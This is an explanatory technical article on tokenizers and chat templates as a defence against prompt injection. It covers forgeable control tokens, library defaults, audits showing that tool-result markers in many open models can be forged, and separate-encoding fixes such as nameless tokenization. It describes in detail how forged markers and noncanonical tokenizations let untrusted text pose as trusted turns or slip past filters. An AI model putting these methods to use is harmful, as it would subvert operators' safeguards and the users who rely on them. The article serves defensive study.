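# The tokenizer as a security boundary in deployed language models

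## How text becomes tokens and what a boundary there could guarantee

A tokenizer converts text into tokens, the units a language model reads. A token is often a fragment of a word, and each has a number called its token ID. The model receives only a single list of these IDs, which contains everything in the conversation: the operator's standing instructions, the user's question, a web page that a search tool fetched, and the model's own earlier replies. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) contrasts this with people, who can tell their own thoughts from someone else's speech because the two reach them through different channels. A language model has one channel, and only labels inside it separate one source from another.

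Those labels are tokens too, so the tokenizer has a security role that its inventors did not have in mind. Engineers adopted the method from data compression, but deployed systems now rely on it to keep trusted structure separate from text that strangers wrote, and to let a filter judge in advance what the model will see. Whether it can do this reliably depends on exactly how characters become IDs, a process simple enough to follow by hand.

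### From characters to vectors

Text inside a computer is a sequence of code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters, including some that are invisible on a screen. Software stores each code point as one to four bytes; an English letter takes one. A tokenizer may first normalize the text, rewriting it so that equivalent Unicode spellings become identical. Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of models and maintains widely used software for running them, treats this step as optional. Its *Components* gives lowercasing as another common example of normalization.

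After normalization, the tokenizer splits the text roughly into words. The main step then breaks those words into tokens, and most current models use byte-pair encoding for this. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a compression technique that repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of bytes in a file with a single unused byte. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. Translation models of the time had fixed vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle any other word. The adapted algorithm starts from single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The number of joins is its only setting. From the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it learns to build "low" and a word-final "er". It can then represent "lower",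 which was not among those words, as those two pieces.

Today's tokenizers usually start from bytes instead of characters, so they can encode any text. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the learned merges in the order it learned them (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Tokens?*). The same text always yields the same tokens, and since merges do not cross the spaces between words, a word with spaces around it yields the same tokens wherever it appears.

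The tokenizer then replaces each token with its ID, which the model uses to look up a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. The ten models studied in *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) have vocabularies of between about 32,000 and 262,000 entries, each with its own vector. The model does not receive a token's spelling, so anything it knows about the letters in a token it has learned indirectly, from the text that surrounds the token in training. Splitting the same text into tokens in two different ways therefore gives the model two different inputs.

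### A tokenizer small enough to check by hand

An example tokenizer covers a language with four characters, a, b, c and @, with IDs 1 to 4. It has three merge rules, in this order: a and b make ab (ID 5); ab and c make abc (ID 6); b and c make bc (ID 7).

To encode the string abc, the tokenizer starts with the three separate letters. The first rule joins a and b, leaving ab and c. The second joins those into abc. The third doesn't apply, because there is no longer a separate b next to a c. The result is the single ID 6.

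Other lists of IDs decode to the same string. A three-letter string has two gaps between letters, and each gap can be cut or left uncut, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to segment it. This vocabulary happens to contain every piece needed for all four.

| Segmentation of abc | Token IDs | Text after decoding | Does the tokenizer produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 6 | abc | yes |
| ab, c | 5, 3 | abc | no |
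| a, bc | 1, 7 | abc | no |
| a, b, c | 1, 2, 3 | abc | no |

The token sequence that a tokenizer produces for a text is that text's canonical tokenization. The other three are noncanonical. A string of n characters has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ segmentations. A real vocabulary lacks many of the pieces, which lowers the count, but it still grows exponentially with length. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) found hundreds of segmentations for "Hello, world".

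The same paper gives exact definitions. Write E for the encoding function, from text to IDs, and D for the decoding function, from IDs to text. An exact tokenizer satisfies D(E(s)) = s for every string s. The reverse does not hold in general, and a list of IDs x is called canonical exactly when E(D(x)) = x. Anyone with the tokenizer can test this by decoding a list, encoding the result and comparing the two lists. In the toy case, 1, 7 decodes to abc, but abc encodes to 6, so the list 1, 7 is not canonical. The first condition also rules out any normalizer that discards information. If a tokenizer lowercases its input, for example, decoding cannot restore the capital letters, and what the model received is not exactly what the sender wrote.

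The order of a tokenizer's merge rules determines the canonical tokenization, which may not be the shortest or most natural one. GPT-2's tokenizer has entries for "Th" and "inging", which would cover the odd word "Thinging" in two tokens, but Vieira and colleagues show that its merge rules produce three: "T", "hing" and "ing". If the toy tokenizer's third rule moved to the top of the list, b and c would merge first and no rule would join a to bc. The canonical tokenization of abc would then become 1, 7, even though the vocabulary and the text had not changed.

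Noncanonical sequences never occur in training data, because the tokenizer prepared that data, but some models can still process them. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 20 benchmarks by randomly splitting the questions into finer pieces than the canonical tokens. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7 percent and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1 percent. When every question was split into single characters, the figures were 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 percent. Models that had not gone through instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to answer requests, mostly produced garbled text from such input, so the tolerance seems to come from that stage.

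An unusual tokenization can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left. When the experimenters grouped them from the right, as people do, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent, with the same text and no retraining. A model can therefore process a noncanonical tokenization correctly and still respond differently than it would to the canonical one, and any security check that examines only the text will miss the difference.

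### Reserved tokens and the chat template

Besides the merges, a tokenizer has a table of added tokens, each pairing a fixed string with an ID. docs.rs' *Module tokenizer*, the reference for Hugging Face's tokenization code, defines this table as a vocabulary "built on top of the Model", where "Model" means the merging algorithm, not the language model. The tokenizer scans incoming text for these strings, assigns the matching IDs, and sends only the remaining text through merging. A comment in the source code of docs.rs' *fastokens 0.2.0*, a faster tokenizer that reads the same file format, describes this order. When matches overlap, the code takes the leftmost, then the longest. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* adds that the merging algorithm never splits entries registered as special.

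Whether the scan for an added entry happens before or after normalization depends on the entry. By default, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation*, special entries match the raw text and other added entries match the normalized text. With a lowercasing normalizer, an ordinary added entry "yesterday" would match "Yesterday" in the input. A check that searches the raw text for forbidden strings may therefore miss variants that match only after normalization.

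Suppose the toy tokenizer also has a table with one entry, which maps the string @@ to ID 8 and marks the start of a turn in a conversation. This is a control token, a reserved token that marks structure. The table lookup splits the text ab@@c into ab, @@, and c, which become 5, 8, 3. Without the table, the tokenizer would treat @@ as two ordinary @ signs and produce 5, 4, 4, 3. Both lists decode to ab@@c.

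Control tokens enter a prompt through the chat template. An application supplies a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content, and the template joins them into one sequence with control tokens marking the boundaries. These markers vary between models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models that were both built from Mistral-7B but use different markers to show who is speaking, and warns that the wrong markers make such models perform drastically worse. The template usually also appends a marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it the model may continue the user's message instead of answering. Some tokenizers add their own start and end markers in a last processing step, so an application that doesn't account for this can end up with duplicates.

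The practice of marking text with role labels is recent and developed without much of a plan. According to Ye and colleagues, people using GPT-3 in 2020 typed labels such as "User:" before their questions to get it to respond as if in a dialogue. In 2022, ChatGPT turned these labels into tags that software inserts and users cannot alter. Tags for tool results and the model's private reasoning followed, each added to meet an immediate engineering need. The tool tag was first used to return the results of simple function calls. Agents, which are models that act through software tools, now receive everything from the outside world through it.

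In the common arrangement, the software writes the template's markers and the messages into a single string and tokenizes it as a whole. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) attributes the difficulty to this arrangement, because the template must be able to produce control tokens and the message content must not, yet the same function encodes both. Suppose the template for the toy tokenizer puts @@ in front of every message. An application that sends two messages, ab and then c, produces the string @@ab@@c and the IDs 8, 5, 8, 3. An application that sends one message, in which a stranger has written ab@@c, produces the same string and the same IDs. No amount of training could teach a model to tell these two cases apart, because it receives identical input in both.

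A different design keeps markers separate from message text. Mistral's early tokenizer wrote instruction markers as ordinary text, so each marker took perhaps three tokens and users could type it themselves. Mistral's *Control Tokens* describes the replacement, in which markers exist only as IDs and have no corresponding string. The software encodes each message separately and places the marker IDs between the results. For the stranger's message above, that would give 8, 5, 4, 4, 3. Other libraries have settings intended to achieve the same result with the shared encoder.

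A filter can check the raw message, the full prompt after the template is applied, or the model's reply. Simple filters search for strings. Others are guard models, which are separate models used to screen text going to or from the main model. A guard model has its own tokenizer, with its own normalizer and merge rules and perhaps a different algorithm. For example, a guard tokenizer whose first merge rule joins b and c splits the string abc into a and bc, while the main model's tokenizer turns the same string into the single token abc.

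### The comparison with SQL injection

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that tokenizers which parse special tokens in input text create vulnerabilities "equivalent to SQL injection attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*). Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting a visitor's text between quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the data early, and the database treats what follows as part of the command. The standard fix is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database never looks for commands in the data.

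A control token corresponds closely to the quotation mark, and the shared encoder to the careless program. The fix is also similar. Only the template can produce the reserved ID, and the same characters in untrusted text are encoded as several smaller tokens. Willison shows both results for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, where a role marker becomes either one reserved ID or six ordinary ones.

Carlini (2023) had drawn a similar comparison a year earlier in *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, to "a new form of command injection", after an accident with GPT-4. During a programming task, the model produced the token that marks the end of a document, then continued with an unrelated passage about obesity. The same marker in a user's message had no effect. Carlini guessed that the serving code stopped at the end-of-conversation token but not at the end-of-document one. OpenAI told him it was not worried about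 anyone exploiting the bug. The case still shows that control tokens matter in a model's output as well as its input, which the SQL comparison leaves out.

The comparison with SQL also has a more serious flaw. A database follows a strict grammar, so data sent separately from commands is not executed. A language model has no such grammar. It has learned from examples what tends to follow a control token, and it may have learned that other input signals a new turn too. Separate encoding determines which token IDs reach the model, but only experiments can show how the model responds to them.

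### What the attacker controls

Most research on this boundary assumes an attacker who can supply text but not token IDs. Yang and colleagues let the attacker choose the text of one message, or of a document that a search step or a tool places into a message. Anyone who uses a model through an interface that accepts text but not token IDs is in that position, and so is anyone whose web page an agent might read. Their attacker also knows the template and every control token, since the makers of open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) publish both, so the defence cannot rely on keeping them secret.

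*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more limited attacker. The attacker controls the contents of one tool result in an otherwise ordinary agent session, but not the system message, the user's task, the tool descriptions or the server configuration. The attack succeeds if the agent calls a tool that the attacker named. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model follows the injected instructions.

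The defender has an advantage under these rules, because tokenization happens on the defender's server. The attacker can write a forged marker, text that imitates a control token, but the defender's software determines whether it reaches the model as one reserved ID or as several ordinary ones. But as Zhan and colleagues point out, the request, the text served and the audit log contain the same string in either case, so an operator who keeps only text cannot find out afterwards which input the model had. Even an operator who keeps the IDs can lose the evidence when turning them back into text, because Hugging Face's decoder drops special tokens by default. For example, if the toy marker counts as special, the IDs 8, 5, 8, 3 decode to plain abc.

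Two kinds of attack fall outside these assumptions. A caller allowed to submit token IDs directly can include the control token, and no change to the encoder will prevent this. An injected instruction may also influence the model through plain language, without imitating any structure. The tokenizer can affect this second attack only by helping the model distinguish where the untrusted text begins and ends.

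### Six candidate guarantees

Under these assumptions, a system that treats its tokenizer as a security boundary might be relying on any of six different properties.

1. Untrusted text cannot produce a control token. Let C be the set of control token IDs that the template uses. Yang and colleagues state the condition as E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker might choose: whatever the text, its encoding contains no member of C. The toy tokenizer with its shared encoder fails at t = @@. Because the condition concerns a program and not a trained model, it is open to proof, and Yang and colleagues single it out as the one part of the prompt injection problem that admits a guarantee instead of a mitigation.

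2. The model treats only control tokens as boundaries. This is a claim about learned behaviour. It fails in the toy system if the model, on reading 4, 4 (the marker spelled out in ordinary signs), acts as though a new turn had begun. Experiments can estimate how often that happens for particular models and attacks.

3. Every reachable token behaves as its text suggests. A token is reachable if some text has a canonical tokenization that contains it. Reachable tokens may still be missing from the training data. If every ab in the toy model's training text happens to stand before a c, the second merge rule always swallows it, and the model never meets ID 5 until somebody types ab by itself. Sennrich and colleagues foresaw this in 2015. Their example was "safeguar", a fragment that had merged into "safeguard" every time it occurred in training, although no such fragment turned up in their tests.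 A vocabulary entry that makes the model behave inconsistently with the text it stands for is a glitch token.

4. The model receives the text a person sees. A reviewer who approves a document looks at shapes on a screen, while the tokenizer works on code points. The two can part company when some code points are invisible, when different ones look alike, or when normalization rewrites the text after the reviewer has read it.

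5. A filter and the model read the same thing. A weak version requires that both receive the same string, after the same normalization and with the same treatment of markers. A strong version requires that they also divide it into the same tokens. The guard model that reads a, bc where the main model reads abc meets the weak version and fails the strong one. Whether that matters depends on whether its judgement changes with the segmentation.

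6. The deployed tokenizer is the one that somebody checked. A tokenizer is a file together with the software that interprets it. Hugging Face's library can load the file from disk, from memory, or by name from the company's public collection, and in the last case it fetches the branch called "main" unless the caller asks for a particular revision. The owner of a model can change what is on that branch. The template and the serving engine, the software that applies the template and the tokenizer and runs the model, can change as well. One reordered merge rule was enough to turn the toy encoding of abc from 6 into 1, 7.

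Some of these properties give little protection without others. If the first holds but the second does not, the attacker can no longer produce ID 8, but doesn't need to if two ordinary @ signs work as well. If the second holds but the first does not, the model responds only to ID 8, but an attacker can forge it. The fifth can hold while the fourth fails, because the filter and the model may agree perfectly about a text that no human reader saw. All of the first five depend on the sixth, since a proof about one encoder does not apply to a server that runs another.

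## Whether ordinary text can produce a control token

The first guarantee requires that no untrusted text t produces a control token when encoded. Formally, E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t, where E encodes untrusted text and C is the set of control token IDs that the chat template uses. The usual arrangement cannot meet this requirement because it uses the same encoder for the template and the messages.

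The template represents its control tokens as strings, which the encoder converts to IDs, so for every control ID c there is a string s such that E(s) contains c. An attacker can produce c by sending s. Better merge rules or a larger vocabulary would not prevent this, because any encoder that converts the template's strings to control IDs will do the same when an attacker sends them.

Software can fix this in two ways. It can encode messages with a separate function that cannot produce a member of C from any string. Or it can keep the shared encoder and remove the marker strings from messages first, which alters what the sender wrote and works only if the list of strings is complete. Several widely used libraries have a setting that comes close to a separate encoder, but their defaults differ.

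### Library settings and their defaults

OpenAI's open-source tokenizer library, tiktoken, has the most cautious default, which is to raise an error when the text contains the string of a special token. According to a comment in GeneNetwork's copy of the source code, this is because special tokens "can be used to trick a model". A developer can change this for individual tokens with two parameters. One lists the strings that may become reserved IDs, and the other lists the strings that trigger the error. If both lists are empty, marker text is treated as ordinary text. In an example from the copy of the same file on Gemfury, a package host, the end-of-document marker becomes one reserved ID when the caller allows it and seven ordinary tokens when both lists are empty.

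Raising an error prevents forgery, but it doesn't suit a program that accepts text from the public, because any user who quoted a marker would make the request fail. The developer has to choose one of the two other behaviours, and only encoding the marker as ordinary text is safe. torchtune, PyTorch's library for fine-tuning language models, does this by calling tiktoken with both lists empty. It then adds the start and end IDs to the result itself.

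Hugging Face's library has the opposite default and turns text that spells a marker into the marker. To prevent this, people usually recommend turning on the option split_special_tokens, which makes the tokenizer break such strings into ordinary pieces. Hugging Face added the option in August 2023, according to Willison.

However, the option applies only to tokens labeled "special". The tokenizer's file stores that label separately for each token, and whoever adds a token has to set it. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the general method for adding tokens registers them as non-special by default. The documentation describes the label mostly in terms of how normalization treats the token. A model maker could easily leave the label off without realizing that it also determines whether a security option works.

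llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, leaves the choice to the programmer. Its tokenizing function takes a yes-or-no argument called parse_special, and the signature that Hackage's *Llama.Internal.Foreign.Tokenize* reproduces gives it no default. With the argument off, control tokens are "treated as plaintext", in the words of Docs.rs' *Function llama_cpp_sys::llama_tokenize*, which documents an earlier version of the function. llama.cpp also includes a server, and there a default does exist. IsaacDynamo (2025), in *server : add parse_special option to /tokenize endpoint (#14783)*, exposed the argument on the address where a caller can ask how a text splits into tokens, and set it to true. That address only reports token IDs, so the default does not by itself open a hole in a chat service. A developer who used it to prepare prompts from untrusted text would still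 get control tokens unless they changed the setting.

llama.cpp has its own file format, and it too depends on how somebody classified each token. A change called *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens (#8228)* taught the conversion script to identify which of a model's user-defined tokens are really control tokens. The correction takes effect only when someone converts the model again, so files from before the change keep their old classification.

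### Encoding messages separately

Mistral's library needs no such option, because its encoder has received only the messages, not the template, since the second version of Mistral's tokenizer. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* explains that this library turns a request directly into integers, while Hugging Face's Transformers library turns it into a string before converting it to integers. The string stage mixes markers with message text.

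Mistral AI's *Tokenizers* describes three layers of software. A raw tokenizer converts between text and IDs, a second layer arranges the pieces of a conversation, and a third checks that the request is valid before passing it to the second. A developer who calls the raw tokenizer directly bypasses the part that separates control tokens from text. vLLM, a widely used serving engine, sends chat requests for Mistral models through all three layers, and its code includes a comment that the plain encoding function should never be used for chat.

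Separate encoding can change the input in other ways. Mistral's earlier tokenizers used a library called SentencePiece, which by default puts a space before each string it encodes, so splitting a prompt into more parts added more spaces. Users who rewrote the format as a single template string often disagreed about where those spaces belonged, and some got better results from their own corrected versions. Mistral's later Tekken tokenizer builds on tiktoken and adds no spaces.

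The protection depends on how the model is served, not on the model itself. Mistral also published template strings for use with Hugging Face's library, and prompts to a model served that way go through the shared encoder, as they do for any other model. Yang and colleagues tested a recent Mistral model, Ministral-3-8B, and found that forged markers reached it as reserved IDs under standard tokenization.

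| Software | Default treatment of marker text | How to get ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| tiktoken | stops with an error | empty both lists |
| Hugging Face | reserved ID | turn on split_special_tokens, which covers special tokens only |
| llama.cpp, tokenizing function | no default | set parse_special to false |
| llama.cpp, server's tokenize address | reserved ID | set parse_special to false |
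| Mistral's library, chat requests | ordinary tokens | nothing to set |

### What hosted services document

Customers of a hosted service usually can't see which encoder it runs. Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, is unusually open about this. Its *Generation Playground* shows every token of a prompt as it reaches the model, with control tokens in one colour and text in another. It also includes a demonstration of a forged marker and a setting called safe_tokenization, which the company presents as a defence against "control-token smuggling". Customers can turn the setting on and off and compare the resulting tokens.

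The evidence for OpenAI is only indirect. In *Special characters causing text loss issues*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user reports that text between certain symbols disappears from prompts before the model answers. The user had run the same text through tiktoken and found nothing wrong. A reply attributes the loss to a measure that stops users' strings from becoming special tokens. This explanation comes from a forum participant, not the company, but the loss is what one would expect if the service deleted marker-like text before tokenizing it.

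### Two audits of published tokenizers

Open-weight models are much easier to study, since anyone can load the tokenizer and test it. In September 2026 Yang and colleagues did this on a large scale, starting with the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public model hub. They excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizer would not load without running code from the repository, which left 256 tokenizers.

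For each one, they first identified the tokens the template uses by running test conversations through it and recording the added-token IDs that came out, since searching the template's source for marker-like strings could give false answers. They then put the corresponding strings in a user's message, in several positions and spellings, and checked whether any of those IDs appeared in the result. They tested both the plain encoder and the function that applies the chat template, and repeated every test with split_special_tokens on.

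With default settings, all 256 tokenizers in the audit turned marker text into control tokens. The template function did the same for all but one of them, although Willison had suggested in 2024 that it ought to handle the problem correctly and said he would like to see confirmation.

With the option turned on, ordinary text could still produce a control token in 145 of 256 tokenizers (56.6 percent). Nearly all of these failures occur because control tokens aren't labeled as special, and 56.2 percent of the models register at least one this way. The markers that most often remained forgeable were those around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning.

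| Family | Tokenizers audited | Forgeable with the option on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0% |
| Other | 132 | 50.8% |
| All | 256 | 56.6% |

Some of these groups are very small. AllenAI has only four tokenizers, so a quarter of them is one. The differences are also weak evidence of how much each company cares about security, because the result depends on a label in a file. Yang and colleagues examined some of the models more closely. The template of Qwen3.8-27B uses eight control tokens, and six of them lack the label. The template of Google's Gemma-4-31B uses thirteen and that of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses four, all of which have the label.

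A likely reason for leaving off the "special" label is that it also affects how a model's reply is turned back into text. Hugging Face's library has a setting that drops all special tokens at this step. This is useful for removing the end-of-turn marker, which no user wants to see. But an application that runs tools needs to find the tool-call markers in the reply, so a model maker has a reason to register those as non-special, and the security option then no longer covers them.

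Zhan and colleagues independently found the same gap using a different sample and counting method. They took the 400 most-downloaded chat models with a usable template and grouped those whose tokenizers behaved identically, which gave 67 distinct configurations. They then encoded each added token's string with the option off and on. If the string produced the same single ID both times, the option had no effect on that token.

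They also checked that an attacker could use each such token, counting it only if its ID appeared in the finished prompt when the string was inside a message and was absent otherwise. The count is a lower bound because it leaves out tokens that the template had already placed in the prompt, and an attacker who adds another copy of one of those still creates a boundary that should not be there.

By this measure, 33 of the 67 configurations leave between 1 and 19 tool or reasoning markers open to forgery with the option on, with a median of 4. These 33 configurations cover 255 of the 400 models, or 64 percent. They are more widely copied than the rest, averaging about eight models each compared with about four. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 13 such markers, GLM-4.5 has 10 and the Qwen3 models have 6, while Llama-3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models have none. Only four of the 400 models leave an ordinary role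 marker open to forgery with the option on, so the option works for plain chat in nearly all of them.

The gap matters for agents because the markers around tool results are among those the option most often fails to cover. With these markers, a hostile web page could end its own tool result early and open another one. The serving engine does not catch this either. Zhan and colleagues placed six chat and tool markers in user messages and then in tool results on vLLM 0.11.0, and all six reached the model as reserved IDs each time.

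### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues propose a fix that does not depend on labels. They call it nameless tokenization because control tokens keep their IDs and vectors but no longer have a string that any encoder will recognize. The method needs no retraining because it changes only the step between text and IDs. It has three parts.

The first is an encoder for content, written E_c. The software saves the tokenizer to a file, empties the table of added tokens, and reloads the tokenizer. It also removes the post-processor, the last stage of the pipeline, which Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* describes as the part that adds markers for the beginning and end of a text. Otherwise, the post-processor would add control tokens to every piece of content. The merge rules and vocabulary are unchanged. In the toy tokenizer, E_c turns ab@@c into 5, 4, 4, 3, because the string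 @@ no longer maps to ID 8.

The template then needs another way to produce its control tokens. The software runs the template with a placeholder where each message would go, so any marker string in the output must have come from the template. It cuts the output at those strings and writes the matching token IDs directly. The method uses only the template's output, not its source code, so one program works for every model family that Yang and colleagues tested.

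The placeholders matter even when no message contains a complete marker. Suppose the toy template puts @@ before each of two messages, a@ and c. The combined string is @@a@@@c. A scan that takes the leftmost match finds the second marker one character too early and produces 8, 1, 8, 4, 3, which moves the @ sign from the first message into the second. Placeholders show where the template's own markers are, so the software produces 8, 1, 4, 8, 3.

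Finally, the software puts the messages back and encodes everything between two control tokens as one run, including any ordinary text that the template wrote. Suppose the toy template writes @@a before each message, with a as a role label, and the message is bc. Both standard tokenization and this method encode abc as one token, which gives 8, 6. Encoding the label and the message separately would give 8, 1, 7, a sequence that never appeared in training. On prompts without an attack, the method matched standard tokenization exactly in every case that Yang and colleagues tested.

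Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder that splits the prompt at the edges of untrusted text. In tests on 120 prompts each for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, splitting added at most one token when the text was encoded in the ordinary way. Encoding whole runs or separate pieces therefore makes little difference, at least for those two models.

The merge rules can only produce IDs from the base vocabulary, and the table, which was the only other way to reach a control ID, is now empty. So if the base vocabulary contains no control IDs, E_c(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t. This proof doesn't require listing the strings an attacker might try.

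That condition does not hold for every model. Zhan and colleagues found that the five tool markers of Kimi-K2 have IDs inside the base vocabulary. The equivalent in the toy tokenizer would be a merge rule that joins two @ signs into ID 8, so text could still produce that ID after the table was emptied. For such cases, they use an encoder that considers every way of dividing the text into vocabulary entries, discards those that use a reserved ID, and picks the remaining division with the fewest tokens. At least one division always remains, because the vocabulary has an entry for each of the 256 possible bytes. On Kimi-K2, this encoder kept out all five IDs and reproduced the original text exactly. However, the shortest division is not always the canonical one, so the model may receive some harmless text divided in an unfamiliar way.

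A programmer could skip the table by calling the merging algorithm directly. Zhan and colleagues tried this and found that it also skips the normalizer and the step that prepares text for merging. Leading spaces disappeared, some accented letters lost their accents, and emoji produced no tokens. None of this raised an error, and the plain English characters in a typical marker came out correctly, so a developer who tested only marker strings would conclude that the code worked.

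Yang and colleagues also tested their encoder experimentally. They generated 16,415 variants of real markers by changing capitalization, spacing, invisible characters and Unicode form, then checked whether any produced a control ID. With no defence, 27.3 percent did. With Hugging Face's option on, the figure was 5.1 percent overall and 18.3 percent for Qwen3.8-27B. It was zero for both nameless tokenization and filters that search for the marker strings. The 27.3 percent probably overstates how well disguises work, because Unicode normalization doesn't change markers written in plain English characters, so those "variants" are identical to the originals. The zero for nameless tokenization adds little to the proof beyond checking that the program implements the design.

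### What removing markers costs

String filters are simple and need no change to the tokenizer, but even one that blocked every variant would also alter harmless text. Stripping @@ from the toy message ab@@c leaves abc, which encodes as the single token 6, so the model receives the same input as if the sender had written abc. Nameless tokenization encodes the message as 5, 4, 4, 3, which decodes to exactly what the sender wrote.

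Yang and colleagues measured this drawback with 200 questions. Each question included, in the user's message, a short block of text containing the model's own markers, such as an extract from a log file. The model had to copy the block exactly, name the first marker, count the markers, or rewrite the block with the markers blacked out. They compared standard tokenization with nameless tokenization and three filters. Stripping deletes the markers, masking replaces them with a placeholder, and escaping replaces their characters with wide lookalikes. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five models from different makers.

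| Treatment of message text | Copy | Name the first | Count | Black out | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokenization | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Stripping | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Masking | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Escaping | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

Standard tokenization does badly because the model has to output a marker to copy it, and if it outputs the reserved ID for the end of a turn, its answer stops there. The shared encoder is therefore a nuisance for honest users as well as a security weakness. For example, a programmer who asks such a model to debug a chat template may get an answer that is cut off partway.

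The models produced no correct copies under any of the three filters, because the original characters never reached them. Masking and escaping preserved the number and positions of the markers, which is enough for counting them and blacking them out. On blacking out, masking and escaping scored 50.0 and 47.6 percent, compared with 41.6 percent for nameless tokenization. Counting stayed below 43 percent under every treatment, so part of the difficulty lies with the models rather than the encoding.

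How much this matters depends on how often markers appear in honest text, which the test does not measure because its blocks are artificial. Zhan and colleagues provide some evidence that markers are rare in the work agents do. They ran their encoder on injection-free tool outputs from two benchmarks that test agents against injected instructions, 545 from AgentDojo and 17 from InjecAgent. No tokens changed for any of three models, so none of the outputs contained a marker, and a filter would have done no harm either. The people who would notice the difference between the encoder and a filter are those who work with chat templates, prompt logs or the source code of AI software.

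Neither group detected a drop in performance on ordinary tasks when using the separate encoder. Yang and colleagues tested it on 296 questions covering sentiment, logical entailment and reading comprehension. Average accuracy was 89.1 percent with standard tokenization and 88.9 percent with the separate encoder. They attribute the difference to one model, GPT-OSS-20B, whose answers vary slightly from run to run even on identical input. Zhan and colleagues ran 57 AgentDojo tasks with no attack, and the success rate was 69.0 percent with their encoder and 64.9 percent without it. That difference is well within random variation, and their test could have reliably detected only a change of about 14 points or more.

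### Where the guarantee stops

The condition covers only the encoding of text, so it does not apply to a caller who sends token IDs. Fireworks AI's interface accepts a list of IDs in place of messages, and according to its documentation, the caller is then responsible for the template and the tokenization. This is reasonable when the caller is a developer with a careful encoder. But if the developer's application builds those IDs from untrusted text with a shared encoder, or passes on IDs from untrusted users, the input bypasses the service's own protections.

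A server can also lose the protection after encoding a message correctly. The safe encoding of the toy message, 5, 4, 4, 3, decodes to ab@@c, and another program that encodes that string again with the shared encoder gets 5, 8, 3. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the defence has to be applied when the tokenizer is called and can't be stored in the string. Any component that turns the prompt back into text on its way to the model, such as a gateway that assembles the conversation and forwards it as one string, would undo the defence. Yang and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by passing prompts to the serving engine as token IDs. To keep the guarantee, a deployment therefore needs an internal route for token IDs that outsiders can't use.

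The software must also identify which text is untrusted. Nameless tokenization applies the simplest rule, which is that only the template's output may contain control tokens and every message counts as content. This works when the application passes messages and tool results to the template as separate items. If the application instead writes its own role markers around a web page and submits it all as one message, the encoder will treat those markers as ordinary text, and the model will not receive the boundaries the developer intended.

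Both audits excluded models that need their own tokenizer code to load, so the exposure of those models is unknown. Even when the encoder works correctly, the forged marker remains in the prompt, spelled out in ordinary tokens that the model can read.

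## How much a control token changes what the model obeys

Even if the encoder keeps control tokens out of untrusted text, an attacker can still imitate a turn marker in ordinary text. The imitation fails only if the model has learned to treat control tokens alone as boundaries between turns, and training on ordinary conversations does little to teach this.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) describes three rules a model could use to decide who wrote a message. It could judge by content, since short requests usually come from users and structured data from tools. It could find the last thing that looks like a turn marker and read the role name after it. Or it could do the same but accept only control tokens as markers. All three rules work on ordinary conversations, but only the third also works under attack.

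| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Copied style | Forged marker in ordinary tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
| Accept any marker, real or imitated | correct | correct | fooled | fooled |
| Accept control tokens only | correct | correct | correct | correct |

The paper shows how little separates the last two rules by constructing a small network with two layers of attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model reads. To find the current role, the network gives each position j in the prompt the score κj + β(n + r + ηf) and reads the role at the highest-scoring position. Here n is 1 if the token at j is a role name, r is 1 if a control token comes just before it, and f is 1 if an imitation of a control token does. The term κj gives later positions a higher score, but β is large enough that recency alone cannot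 determine which position is read. The setting η, between 0 and 1, determines how much an imitation adds to the score.

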